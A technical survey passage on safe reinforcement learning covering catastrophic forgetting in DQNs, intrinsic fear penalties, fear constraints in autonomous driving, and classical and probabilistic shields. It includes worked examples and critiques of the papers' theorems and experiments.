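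A larger replay buffer only delays the problem. Suppose an agent fails 1,000 times in its first million steps and never again. If the buffer holds the latest million steps, the last failure is gone by step two million. If the buffer keeps everything, then by step ten million only one stored step in 10,000 is a failure. A random batch of 32 steps then includes a failure about once in 312 updates. The other updates adjust the weights to suit the states the agent now visits.

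Other researchers have seen the same pattern. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 2D Physics-Based Object Manipulation in Clutter* (2023) describes a DQN with a buffer of 1 million steps whose performance fell sharply at around 4 million steps, and attributes the drop to the loss of old failures from the buffer. According to *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017), forgetting persists despite experience replay and the use of an older copy of the network to compute targets. It suggests a second cause: a DQN learns values rather than the policy itself, so when two actions have nearly equal values, a small error can change which one it chooses.

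The most direct evidence of forgetting comes from *Trial without Error* (2017), a study of human oversight during training. A human overseer first blocked all of an agent's catastrophic actions. The agent then continued training without blocking, but received a large negative reward for each catastrophe. Its catastrophe rate settled at a low level above zero. To find out why, the researchers examined the action probabilities of an ordinary agent that had mastered the video game Pong. The probability of a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion, which was appropriate, and 0.3. Both agents used A3C, an algorithm that learns a policy directly and has no replay buffer, so forgetting is not limited to DQNs.

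### Replaying failures more often

Lipton and colleagues tried showing the network more failures by sampling them preferentially from memory, but these methods did no better than the ordinary DQN. *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018) tested a related idea on an agent that still crashed periodically after hundreds of millions of steps. The program saved the starting state of each episode that ended in a negative reward and began some later episodes from those states. The agent navigated more cautiously, but its average reward per episode did not improve.

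Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025), in *Of Mice and Machines*, changed behaviour more successfully. They compared eight laboratory mice with simulated agents in an arena where a robot chased the mouse and puffed air at it. The agents received +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a puff. The mice reached the goal uncaught in 86% of runs and the agents in about 80%. The agents ran straight for the goal, while about 70% of the mice's trajectories followed the walls. Prioritised experience replay, a standard technique that repeats the most surprising steps more often, sped up learning but barely changed the agents' routes. In tests of 5,000 steps, training worked best when half of each batch was negative experiences. Multiplying the penalties by 200 made the agents' paths more varied and brought them closer to the walls.

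The longer experiments relied mainly on the multiplied penalty, which makes them weak evidence about memory. With a multiplier of 200, the penalty for a puff is 200 times the reward for reaching the goal, so even an agent with perfect memory would become more cautious.

### The algorithm

Intrinsic fear uses a second network, the fear model, to store information about past failures. The designer does not have to know in advance which states are dangerous, but the agent needs a way to detect a failure once it has happened, such as an impact sensor on a car.

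1. The agent acts as an ordinary DQN does, and the program stores each step in the replay buffer.
2. When the detector registers a failure, the program looks back through the episode. It adds the last $k_r$ states to a list of danger states and the earlier ones to a list of safe states. The number $k_r$ is the fear radius. If the episode was shorter than the fear radius, all its states go on the danger list.
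3. After every step, the program trains the fear model on a small batch, half from each list, with the label 1 for danger and 0 for safe. The model learns to give each state $s$ a score $d(s)$ between 0 and 1.
4. The program also updates the Q-network, but subtracts the fear score of the next state from the usual target:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda_t\, d(s')$$

If the next state is a failure, nothing follows it and the target is simply $r - \lambda_t$.

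5. The weight $\lambda_t$ rises in a straight line from 0 to its full value, the fear factor $\lambda$, over a number of steps that the designer chooses.

Suppose the robot wanders inland for 12 turns, steps onto the ledge on turn 13 and falls on turn 15. With a fear radius of 5, the danger states are the ones from which it made its last five moves. Two of these are on the ledge and three are inland, because the program labels states by time, not place. If another run puts the same inland spots on the safe list, the fear model will learn an intermediate score for them.

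Suppose the fear factor is 2, the fear model scores the next ledge position at 0.8, and the best action from there is worth 18. The ordinary target for the step is −1 + 18 = 17. Intrinsic fear subtracts 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, which lowers the target to 15.4. The targets for earlier steps include this lower value, so the penalty also lowers the value of earlier states that the fear model scores as safe.

Half of every training batch for the fear model consists of danger states, however long ago the last failure happened. The fear model can therefore still recognise danger after the DQN's replay buffer no longer contains any failures. If the DQN's estimates drift and the agent starts moving towards the edge again, the fear penalty corrects the estimates while the agent is still a few steps away, without the agent having to fall again.

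### What the fear score measures

Lipton and colleagues describe the fear score as a probability, but training on balanced batches inflates it when danger is rare. Suppose 1% of visits to a state lead to failure within the fear radius, and 1% of all recorded states are danger states. The state then makes up the same share of both lists, so half of its appearances in the balanced batches are labeled as danger, and a perfectly trained fear model scores it 0.5.

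This calculation is not in either version of the paper, but it follows from the sampling rule. In general, if a fraction $p$ of visits to a state are dangerous and the fraction over all recorded states is $b$, the score is

$$d = \frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b) + b(1-p)}.$$

When $b$ is 1%, a state with a true danger of 0.1% scores 0.09, and one with a true danger of 10% scores 0.92. The fear model ranks states correctly but measures danger relative to the average. If half the recorded states are on the ledge and half are inland, where the danger is zero, the ledge scores about 0.67 whether its true danger is 1% or 0.1%. A designer who knew the base rate could invert the formula to recover the true probability, but the algorithm uses the raw score.

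### The price of a fall

The fear factor also penalises failure, but indirectly. Suppose intrinsic fear subtracts $p$ from the robot's reward for every step it attempts on the ledge. Each step has a 1% chance of a fall, so on average the robot attempts 100 steps and loses $100p$ in reward for every fall. An agent that maximises average return will therefore choose the same route as it would if only falls were penalised, by $100p$ each.

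The robot attempts 3.94 ledge steps in an average crossing, so a penalty of $p$ per step lowers the value of the ledge from 15.27 to $15.27 - 3.94p$. The robot switches to the detour, which has a value of 10, once $p$ exceeds about 1.34. This is equivalent to a penalty of 134 per fall, the same point at which it switches under an ordinary penalty. If the fear model scores the ledge at 0.67, $p$ reaches 1.34 at a fear factor of 2.

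Neither version of the paper makes this conversion, but it shows how the method can become too cautious. If the ledge were ten times safer, with a 0.1% chance of a slip per step, the robot would still abandon it once the per-step penalty exceeded 1.48, which is now equivalent to a penalty of 1,484 per fall. The balanced fear score hardly changes either, so a fear factor chosen for the first ledge also keeps the robot off the second, at about ten times the penalty per fall that the designer intended.

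A robot that already has a good fear model learns faster with intrinsic fear than with an ordinary penalty, because the model lowers its reward from its first step on the ledge, before any fall.

### The theorems and their premises

Subtracting fear from the reward changes the problem, so the best policy for the new problem may perform poorly on the original. The 2016 paper argues informally that the original optimal policy remains optimal if it never enters a danger state and the fear model scores every safe state 0. That policy then receives no penalty, while policies that enter danger states lose return.

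The first theorem in the 2018 revision relaxes "never" to "rarely". Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1, and let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that the optimal policy is in a danger state. The best policy under intrinsic fear then loses at most $\lambda\varepsilon$ in average return per step. The reasoning is short. Write $\eta$ for the average return without the fear charge, $\eta_F$ for the average after subtracting it, $\pi^*$ for the optimal policy and $\pi_F$ for the best policy under fear:

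$$\eta(\pi_F) \;\ge\; \eta_F(\pi_F) \;\ge\; \eta_F(\pi^*) \;\ge\; \eta(\pi^*) - \lambda\varepsilon$$

The first step holds because the penalty is never negative. The second holds because $\pi_F$ is by definition the best policy once the penalty applies. The third holds because the optimal policy is penalized by at most $\lambda$ on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its steps.

The guarantee is weaker when the fear factor is larger. On Adventure Seeker, the main test problem, Lipton and colleagues set the fear factor to 40. Rewards in that problem lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can lose more than 1 per step, and a bound of $40\varepsilon$ is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below 2.5%. Even at 1%, the bound is 0.4. For the theorem to guarantee a loss of no more than 0.05, the optimal policy would have to spend less than one step in 800 in danger. With the fear factor of 0.5 used on the Atari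 games, and rewards scaled to the same range, the optimal policy could spend one step in ten in danger with the same guarantee.

The bound is a worst case, and the actual loss can be much smaller. In Adventure Seeker, the reward for each turn is the player's height on a hill. If fear kept the player at a height of 0.85 when the best policy would stay at 0.95, the loss would be only 0.1 per turn.

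A more serious limitation is the premise that a good policy stays away from danger. On the ledge, the policy with the highest expected return spends its whole journey next to the drop, so $\varepsilon$ is close to 1 and the theorem allows a loss as large as the fear factor itself. Lipton and colleagues accept that some problems are like this, such as reaching a pot of gold near the edge of a cliff. They think a self-driving car is different, because it should never have to come within a split second of killing someone. But their own example of a robot barber fits the premise badly, because the barber earns more reward for a closer shave and the catastrophe lies just beyond the best one. With a wide fear radius, the barber would presumably stop well short of the best shave.

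The second theorem bounds the additional loss when the fear model misclassifies states. The bound shrinks as the number of training examples grows, while a larger fear factor increases the loss from each mistake. Guarantees of this type normally assume that the training examples resemble the cases the classifier handles later. That assumption is doubtful here because the agent's policy keeps changing, which changes the set of states it visits.

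### Experiments with intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues built Adventure Seeker, a one-dimensional problem, to expose forgetting. The player starts in the middle half of a slope that runs from 0 to 1. Each move takes the player 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The episode terminates when the player falls off either end. The solution is to pick a height, climb when below it and descend when above it. The DQN quickly learned a nearly optimal rule of this kind, but then alternated between it and a policy of always moving right, which leads off the top. Its catastrophe rate soon became constant despite further training.

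With a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40 phased in over 1,000 moves, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 episodes. This result is striking, but the problem suits the method. Five moves cover 0.05 on average, so the fear radius marks only a narrow band at each end, and an agent can earn nearly the maximum reward without entering it. The 2016 experiments also didn't include a DQN penalized 40 only for falling, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from lowering the reward within the band.

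**Cart-Pole** is a standard problem in which the agent moves a cart left and right to balance a pole on it. The agent fails if the pole falls to either side or the cart runs off either end of the track. An ordinary DQN typically failed 4,000 to 5,000 times and kept failing at a constant rate. With the short fear radius that Lipton and colleagues tried first, some agents failed only a few hundred times over millions of steps, while others did not learn to avoid failure. In the unsuccessful runs, the fear model's scores exceeded 0.5 for exactly the five moves before a failure, when it was too late to save the pole. In the more successful runs, the scores were often between 0.1 and 0.5, which distinguished a slight tilt from one the agent could not correct.

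They therefore raised the fear radius to 20, so that some states would appear on both lists and receive intermediate scores. But early in training the pole falls in fewer than 20 moves, so every state goes on the danger list. They phased in the fear factor over a million steps, which gave the agent time to produce longer episodes first. With these settings, agents with intrinsic fear did far better than ordinary DQNs. The experiment shows that a radius can be too small as well as too large, and that the right value depends on how many moves the agent needs to recover, which a designer may not know beforehand.

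**The Atari experiments** used Seaquest, Asteroids and Freeway, with a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots fish and has to surface for oxygen. Each lost life counted as a catastrophe. Averaged over three runs, the agents with intrinsic fear scored significantly higher than the DQN but had a similar catastrophe rate. They seemed to lose fewer lives early on and later to accept more deaths in exchange for more points. In the 2018 revision, intrinsic fear also outperformed the DQN on Asteroids. On Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the DQN never scored within the time limit, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned to play.

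The Seaquest result does not support intrinsic fear as a safety method. A fear factor of 0.5 is a small penalty, and an agent that maximises reward minus fear will risk danger whenever the points are worth more than the penalty. In Seaquest, intrinsic fear seems to have helped the agent learn by steering exploration away from unproductive deaths, which may explain the better scores. The same effect may also explain the result on Freeway, where the agent earns nothing until it has crossed the whole road.

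Lipton and colleagues acknowledge further limits. The method might fail where a single action can cause a catastrophe from any state, because the fear model then has no lead-up to detect. It also has to collect failures in the environment before it can learn from them.

### Learning fear from examples

Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, removed the need for the agent to fail first. They trained the fear model on examples before the agent started to learn, an idea they took from the way people learn fear through the warnings of others. The task, Sidewalk, is a simulated walk along a street to a goal, and the agent sees only part of its surroundings. Walking into the road ends the episode without a negative reward, so the reward does not distinguish a fatal step from the end of an unsuccessful walk.

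They prepared 38 short image sequences in which someone approaches the fatal area in three moves, and 38 in which the three moves lead elsewhere. A network with an external memory learned to tell the two kinds apart. As the agent walked, the network compared its last three views with these examples and subtracted a penalty from the reward if the resemblance exceeded a threshold. Lowering the threshold meant that looser resemblances were also penalized. An earlier version, the stimulus method, evaluated single images instead of sequences.

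The agents learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm, for 1,000 episodes of at most 150 steps. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Method | Episode length | Total fear penalty per episode | Highest task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without fear | 115.1 | 0 | none |
| Stimulus method | 60.8 | −29.6 | 0.028 |
| Sequences, threshold 0.25 | 128.7 | −6.2 | 0.057 |
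| Sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135.4 | −3.6 | 0.026 |
| Sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108.0 | −9.5 | 0.082 |

The stimulus method almost halved the length of an episode. Sanchez and colleagues explain that it always produced at least a small penalty, wherever the agent was. The best way to avoid further penalties was to end the episode. The averages in the table work out at a penalty of about 0.49 per step, while the reward for reaching the goal was at most 1. If the agent needed three more steps to reach the goal, the total penalty for those steps would therefore exceed the reward.

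The ledge example shows the same effect. Suppose a badly trained fear model subtracts a penalty $c$ from the robot's reward at every step, inland as well as on the ledge. The ledge is then worth $15.27 - 3.94c$ and the detour $10 - 10c$, so the robot prefers the ledge to the detour at any penalty, because the ledge is shorter. If $c$ exceeds about 5.5, the robot does better than either route by deliberately stepping off the edge on its first move, for a return of $-1 - c$. A fear penalty deters an agent from danger only if the agent can reach a place where the penalty is lower.

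With sequences and a threshold of 0.25 or 0.60, episodes lasted 12% to 18% longer than without fear. But none of the agents learned the task. Average task reward was at most 0.001 for every method in the table, compared with 0.769 for an earlier method that started from a known optimal policy. Sanchez and colleagues attribute this to PPO's weak exploration, and PPO without fear never found the goal. The longer survival is a modest achievement, because an agent can survive by keeping away from the road and making no progress toward the goal. In one run with the lowest threshold, an agent moved to a spot where the fear penalty was zero and avoided anything that resembled danger.

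### Fear as a constraint

A different remedy for the hidden price is to let the program set the fear factor. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, did this in a system for self-driving cars called SAGE. Its fear signal comes from an ensemble of networks that predict the next state and the chance of a safety violation. The signal is a weighted average of that chance, $\hat c$, and the networks' uncertainty, $\hat\sigma$:

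$$F = \beta\,\hat c + (1-\beta)\,\hat\sigma$$

SAGE treats this fear as the cost in a constrained MDP and limits its average to a target $F_0$. The weight $\lambda$ on fear rises when the measured average is above the target and falls when it is below. For example, if the target is 0.10, the average is 0.15 and the step size is 1, a weight of 2 rises to 2.05. A cautious policy that stays well under the target is therefore penalized less and less for fear, which lets it become bolder.

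The designer now chooses a level of fear instead of how heavily to penalize it. The level is easier to interpret, but only to the extent that the fear signal is accurate, and the signal partly measures unfamiliarity. Because the limit applies only to the average, a target of 0.05 would let a car spend 50 of every 1,000 steps at the maximum fear of 1 if the signal were zero the rest of the time. SAGE guards against the worst outcomes separately, by treating a safety violation as the end of the run and giving it a large negative value. Hu and colleagues calculate this value so that a path leading to a violation always ranks below one that stays safe.

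SAGE was tested on driving scenarios from Waymo's recorded traffic. In the adversarial versions, other vehicles drove more dangerously, for instance by cutting in suddenly. The table shows results for 100 scenarios not used in training, averaged over five random seeds. SAC is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and FNI-RL is an earlier method that also learns to predict danger.

| Method | Normal: success | Normal: collisions | Adversarial: success | Adversarial: collisions | Adversarial: speed |
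|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 71.0% | 21.2% | 46.8% | 43.8% | 8.38 m/s |
| FNI-RL | 83.8% | 12.4% | 63.8% | 29.0% | 8.07 m/s |
| SAGE | 88.4% | 8.8% | 79.6% | 13.2% | 7.94 m/s |

In adversarial traffic, SAGE had less than a third as many collisions as SAC while driving about 5% more slowly. The comparison does not show how much of this difference came from the fear constraint, because SAGE also used an expert controller during training. The expert took over whenever fear exceeded a second threshold, and the car then learned to imitate the expert's actions. This threshold falls when the networks predict the car's surroundings badly, so the expert takes over sooner in unfamiliar situations.

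In tests with a real wheeled robot on four indoor courses, SAGE reached the goal in all 80 trials, compared with 47 for SAC and 70 for HG-DAgger. HG-DAgger learns from human demonstrations and corrections without a fear signal, so expert guidance alone may account for much of the improvement over SAC. On one course, an obstacle repeatedly crossed the robot's path. The expert usually stopped abruptly, but after several rounds of training the robot learned to steer behind the obstacle, which was less cautious but still avoided a collision. Hu and colleagues warn that the fear signal can be badly calibrated in very unusual situations or when sensors fail, so the expert may take over too late or unnecessarily.

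## Shields that rule out failure

Intrinsic fear only discourages dangerous actions, whereas a shield blocks them. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the idea for hardware designs that are too complex to prove correct. Its example is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The controller may have sensors, pedestrian buttons and elaborate timing rules, but the engineers need to be certain of only three things: the two roads never have green at the same time, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green never passes from one road to the other without a moment of red for both. The shield is a small extra circuit that checks each of the controller's outputs against these rules and changes an output only if it would break one. The engineers then need to certify only the shield.

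Alshiekh and colleagues use a learning agent in place of the controller. Shielding suits reinforcement learning because the shield checks only the agent's actions, not how the agent chooses them. An earlier method, *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (2015), also let an agent learn within a set of actions known to be safe, but Alshiekh and colleagues say it does not work with neural networks and other function approximators.

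### What the designer supplies

The designer first states the safety rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. **G** means "at every step from now on" and **X** means "at the next step".

The main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and a closed valve lets in nothing. The energy used by the heater depends on the water level in a way that nobody knows in advance, and the agent has to learn to keep it low. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. With one time step per second, the rules are:

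$$\mathbf{G}(\text{level} > 0) \;\wedge\; \mathbf{G}(\text{level} < 100)$$

$$\mathbf{G}\big((\text{open} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\text{close}) \rightarrow \mathbf{XX}\,\text{close} \wedge \mathbf{XXX}\,\text{close}\big)$$

$$\mathbf{G}\big((\text{close} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\text{open}) \rightarrow \mathbf{XX}\,\text{open} \wedge \mathbf{XXX}\,\text{open}\big)$$

The second line means that if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must also be closed at the two steps after that. The third line is the same rule for opening.

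All of these are safety rules in the technical sense that any violation shows up after a finite number of steps. "The robot reaches the charger within 30 minutes" is also a safety rule, but "the robot eventually reaches the charger" is not, because a robot that has not arrived after a year might still do so. A shield leaves progress toward such a goal to the agent. It can still help by keeping the agent out of states from which the goal is impossible, for instance by not letting a drone drain its battery on the way, as Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) explain in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

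A program translates the rules into an automaton, a simple state machine that tracks the parts of the past relevant to those rules. The tank's automaton has six ordinary states, which record whether the valve is open or closed and whether this is its first second at that setting, its second, or a later one.

The designer also supplies an abstraction, a simplified model of the environment that lists the possible next states without their probabilities. It must include everything the real environment can do, and it may include more. For the tank, Alshiekh and colleagues divide the water level into 100 ranges of one litre. If the level is between 50 and 51 litres and the valve is open, one second later it may be in the same range or in either of the next two. The heater is left out because it does not affect safety. Könighofer and colleagues likewise suggest leaving the temperature and the destination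 out of a delivery drone's model, which can make it much smaller.

### The game and the winning region

The shield comes from a game in which the environment is the agent's opponent. Each position in the game combines a state of the automaton with a state of the abstraction, which gives 6 × 100 = 600 positions for the tank. Two more positions represent failure and environment behavior that the abstraction rules out. The agent wins if the game never reaches failure, and the winning region is the set of positions from which the agent can guarantee a win whatever the environment does.

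1. A program combines the automaton and the abstraction into the game.
2. It marks the failure position.
3. It marks every position where each of the agent's actions could lead to a marked position, and repeats this until there is nothing new to mark. The unmarked positions are the winning region.
4. At each position in the winning region, the shield forbids the actions that could lead out of the region and allows all the others.

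Under the automaton's labels, a tank level above 99 litres or below 1 litre is a failure. When the valve has to stay open for one more second, the level can rise by 2 litres and the agent can't prevent it, so the program marks all such positions above 97 litres. It then marks positions above 95 litres where the valve has to stay open for two more seconds. Opening a closed valve above 93 litres could lead to one of these marked positions, so the shield forbids it. The position before opening stays unmarked because the agent can keep the valve closed.

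The lower limit works the same way. The tank can lose 3 litres in three seconds with the valve closed, so the shield forbids closing the valve when the tank holds less than 4 litres. The level might stay the same if nobody uses hot water, but that isn't guaranteed.

### The worst case and a typical opening

The limit of 93 litres assumes maximum inflow for three seconds while no water leaves the tank. With mid-range flows of 1.5 litres in and 0.5 litres out each second, an opening adds only 3 litres. The table compares the two cases. Its fourth column assumes, for illustration, that both flows vary independently from second to second and that every value in their ranges is equally likely.

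| Level at opening | Typical level after 3 seconds | Worst level after 3 seconds | Chance of passing 99 litres | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93 litres | 96 | 99 | 0% | Allows |
| 94 litres | 97 | 100 | 0.14% | Forbids |
| 95 litres | 98 | 101 | 8.1% | Forbids |
| 96 litres | 99 | 102 | 50% | Forbids |

The shield treats an opening at 94 litres exactly like one at 96 litres, although the first passes the 99-litre mark about once in 720 attempts and the second passes it half the time. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that not distinguishing improbable events from likely ones may be overly conservative, though they think some safety-critical applications need this approach.

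The shield reduces the agent's performance only slightly in the tank example. The agent can no longer open the valve when the tank is almost full, which matters only if the heater uses the least energy at that level. The shield reduces performance more on the ledge, where it closes the whole route.

### Listing the safe actions or correcting the chosen one

A shield can act before or after the agent's decision. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions at every step, and the agent chooses from the list. If $g$ is the position in the game, $l$ is the latest observation, $\delta$ gives the next position and $W$ is the winning region, the list is

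$$\lambda(g,l) = \{a : \delta(g,l,a) \in W\}.$$

A post-posed shield lets the agent choose first. If the action is on the list of allowed actions, the shield passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, the shield replaces it with an allowed one. Both shields use the same list, so computing one is no harder than computing the other, as *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) notes.

The choice between a preemptive and a post-posed shield depends mostly on the learning algorithm. Könighofer and colleagues point out that DQN and PPO have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, which makes a preemptive shield easy to add. Other algorithms may need substantial changes. A post-posed shield works with almost any agent, including one that has finished training.

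The basic shield's weakness is that it replaces an unsafe action with an arbitrary safe one. This makes no difference in the tank, where the only alternative to opening the valve is to leave it closed. But when a robot tries to go north, the shield may send it south even though east would have been better. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the agent rank several actions. The shield executes the highest-ranked safe action and makes its own choice only if none of them is safe.

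Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, found that agents trained with a shield performed better than agents that received one only after training. An agent that trains without a shield optimises its policy as if every action were allowed, and the shield's later corrections disrupt that policy. In one of their tasks, a player keeps a ball bouncing by hitting it, with a penalty of 1 per hit and 1,000 if the ball comes to rest. An agent with no shield at all learned a nearly optimal strategy of about 48 hits in two minutes, but it still sometimes let the ball come to rest.

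### Rewarding a corrected action

Suppose the tank holds 95 litres and the agent tries to open the valve. A post-posed shield keeps it closed, and the agent receives a reward of 0.4 for that second. The agent uses this reward to update its estimate for keeping the valve closed, the action taken. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to update the agent's estimate for opening the valve.

**With a penalty**, the agent updates its estimate for opening as though it had received a negative reward, say −1. It can then learn that opening at 95 litres is a mistake without ever overfilling the tank. But its final policy may still contain unsafe actions, for example in states it rarely visited during training, so the shield has to stay in place.

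**With the actual reward**, the agent credits the 0.4 to opening as well. The two actions then have the same effect and earn the same reward at 95 litres, so the agent has no reason to prefer the safe one. An optimal policy may try to open the valve at that level, which does no harm as long as the shield blocks it. Here too the shield must stay, and removing it would probably be more dangerous, because nothing in training discouraged the unsafe action.

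Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the action the shield executed instead of the one the agent proposed. If the agent makes no other update, its estimate for opening does not change. An agent that keeps its Q-values in a table and starts with a high value for opening would therefore keep proposing it indefinitely.

### Three guarantees and their premises

**Correctness** means that the agent never breaks the safety rules and always has at least one action available. The shield is correct because the game starts in the winning region, every position there has an action that keeps the game inside it, and the shield allows only such actions. This holds for any learning algorithm, however badly it has learned so far.

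The guarantee depends on the abstraction. If a surge added 5 litres to the tank in one second, which the abstraction rules out, the game would count as won for the agent and the shield would stop restricting it. Alshiekh and colleagues designed the game this way because the agent only has to play correctly in environments that match the abstraction. On the ledge, if the designer forgot to model slips, the shield would allow every step of the crossing, and the robot would fall as often as it did without a shield. The guarantee also depends on correct observations. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a vision system that misclassifies an object, an error that a shield can't prevent.

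**Minimal interference** means that the shield forbids an action only if it has to. The proof shows that for every forbidden action there is an environment, consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, in which the action creates a chance of failure that no later behaviour can remove. This may not be the real environment. If the tank's pipe never delivered more than 1.5 litres a second, opening the valve at 94 litres would raise the level to at most 98.5. The shield would still forbid it, and would still count as minimally interfering, because the abstraction allows for 2 litres a second.

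**Convergence** means that a learning algorithm that finds an optimal policy in ordinary MDPs also finds one with a shield, because the environment and the shield together form another MDP. The optimal policy is then the best one that the shield permits, which on the ledge is the detour. For the proof to hold, the agent generally has to observe the shield's state as well as the environment's. For instance, closing the valve at 90 litres has a different effect depending on whether it opened one second ago or a minute ago. The shield must also choose replacement actions in the same way throughout training, since otherwise the agent's environment would keep changing as it learns.

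### How a coarse abstraction forbids safe actions

The shield's restrictions depend on the size of the ranges as well as the flow rates. Suppose the designer divides the tank into ranges of 10 litres instead of one. If the shield's input is only that the level is between 70 and 80 litres, it has to allow for a level just under 80. After one second with the valve open, the level could then be in the range from 80 to 90. Allowing for the top of that range too, the level could be between 90 and 99 after two seconds and too high after three. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve at 70 litres or above, although the water can't rise by more than 6 litres. By the same reasoning, it forbids closing the valve below 30 litres instead of below 4.

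If the abstraction divides the tank's level into only three ranges, no shield exists. Under this abstraction, opening the valve for three seconds could raise the level above the limit, even from the lowest range. Leaving the valve closed could run the tank dry, so no position is in the winning region.

Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, describe a system whose state is a point circling the centre of a square, where there is a round obstacle. A point that starts outside the obstacle never enters it. They divided the square into a grid of 16 cells and marked every cell that touched the obstacle as unsafe. They then marked every cell containing a point that moves to an unsafe cell, and repeated this step until all 16 cells were unsafe.

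Smaller cells soon become too numerous to compute, so Brorholt and colleagues instead described each point by its angle and its distance from the centre. A circling point keeps the same distance, so it never crosses into a cell nearer the obstacle, and the program marked no further cells as unsafe. In their three case studies, such changes of coordinates often shrank the grid by several orders of magnitude. They knew enough about the first two systems to choose suitable coordinates, and used a heuristic method for the third.

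Where even the possible moves between cells are too hard to calculate, the 2023 study of hybrid systems estimated them by simulating the system from a sample of points in each cell. A sample can miss a dangerous move, so this method cannot guarantee safety, but the resulting controllers were safe in statistical tests.

### Experiments with absolute shields

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on several small tasks and on the Atari game Seaquest. The version published in 2018 replaced Seaquest with a maze based on Pac-Man. SARSA, one of the algorithms used for the tank, is closely related to Q-learning.

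| Task | Learning algorithm | What the shield prevents | Time to compute the shield | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 grid | Q-learning | Hitting walls, staying on a bomb for more than two steps | 2 s | Tended to learn faster |
| 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | Q-learning | Hitting walls or the opponent | 0.6 s | One version found the best path |
| Driving around a block | DQN | Hitting walls | 2 s | Learned faster, never crashed |
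| Seaquest | DQN | Running out of oxygen, surfacing too early without divers | Not reported | Similar score, no violations |
| Water tank | Q-learning and SARSA | Overflow, running dry, switching too soon | Under 1 s | Reached the best policy much sooner |
| Pac-Man maze | Approximate Q-learning | Hitting the ghost | Under 7 s | Cleared the maze from the first episode |

On both grids, the robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order. Only the agents without a shield had a negative total reward in any episode. On the smaller grid, a large penalty for unsafe actions was a poor substitute for a shield, because the agent with the penalty never reached the highest reward.

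On the larger grid, the agent found the best path only when it submitted a ranking of three actions instead of a single action and received no penalty for actions the shield corrected. Penalizing corrections can therefore reduce performance even though the shield has already removed the danger.

The shielded agent learned faster partly because it made more updates. When the shield corrected an action, the agent updated its estimates for both the proposed action and the executed one. If it ranked three actions, it could make up to four updates in one step, while an agent without a shield made one. The comparison therefore does not isolate the benefit of avoiding failures.

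In Seaquest, intrinsic fear had raised the score but had not made the agent safer. The shield left the score about the same and always enforced its two rules. But these rules cover only oxygen and surfacing, so the submarine could still collide with other objects. The shield also read the depth and oxygen level directly from the simulator, while the agent received only the screen image. A real submarine would need reliable sensors to measure depth and oxygen.

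The 2017 version concludes that shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones in every task and better in most. The 2018 version, which omits Seaquest, reports an improvement in every task. None of these tasks was a hard test for excessive caution. The grid experiments used exact models of the environment, so they could not show how much a coarse abstraction would hurt performance, and in the tank task the agents reached an optimal policy with or without a shield.

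Könighofer and colleagues later trained a simulated delivery drone to avoid buildings and a second drone. Their shield assumed that the second drone was trying to cause a collision, so the guarantee covered anything it might do. Over five runs, the shielded agent never collided and learned the task in much less time than the unshielded agent, which eventually earned a similar reward after many collisions. In another task, wind had a 5% chance of blowing the drone off course at each step. A shield that permitted no risk made the drone fly all the way around the buildings, and it earned less reward than drones whose shields tolerated a small risk.

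## Shields that permit a limited chance of failure

A shield that permits no risk can reduce performance, as with the drone in the wind, and is impossible if every action carries some risk. A probabilistic shield takes the size of the risk into account. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) presents one that blocks an action only if it is much more dangerous than the safest action available.

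### Comparing each action with the safest one

For each action $a$, a program calculates $v(a)$, the minimum failure probability after that action. The lowest of these values, $v^*$, belongs to the safest action. The shield allows $a$ if

$$\delta \cdot v(a) \le v^*,$$

where the designer chooses $\delta$ between 0 and 1. At $\delta = 0.5$, an action may be up to twice as dangerous as the safest one. At $\delta = 1$ only the safest actions remain, and at $\delta = 0$ the shield blocks nothing.

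Jansen and colleagues chose a relative threshold because an absolute one can leave the agent with no permitted action when every option is dangerous. A threshold based on a ratio always permits the safest action.

The ratio makes the shield lenient in dangerous places and strict in safe ones. If the safest action has a 10% chance of failure, $\delta = 0.5$ permits anything up to 20%. If the safest action has a 0.1% chance, the same shield blocks an action with 0.3%. If the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every action with any risk, for any $\delta$ above 0. On the ledge, the robot can always step inland safely, so this shield blocks the ledge just as a classical shield would. In all of Heck and colleagues' test problems, the agent could avoid failure completely, and the ratio shield behaved exactly like the classical one.

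They therefore also tested an additive version, which uses the difference between the two probabilities instead of their ratio. With an allowance of one percentage point, it lets the robot take any single step on the ledge.

### Pac-Man and the warehouse

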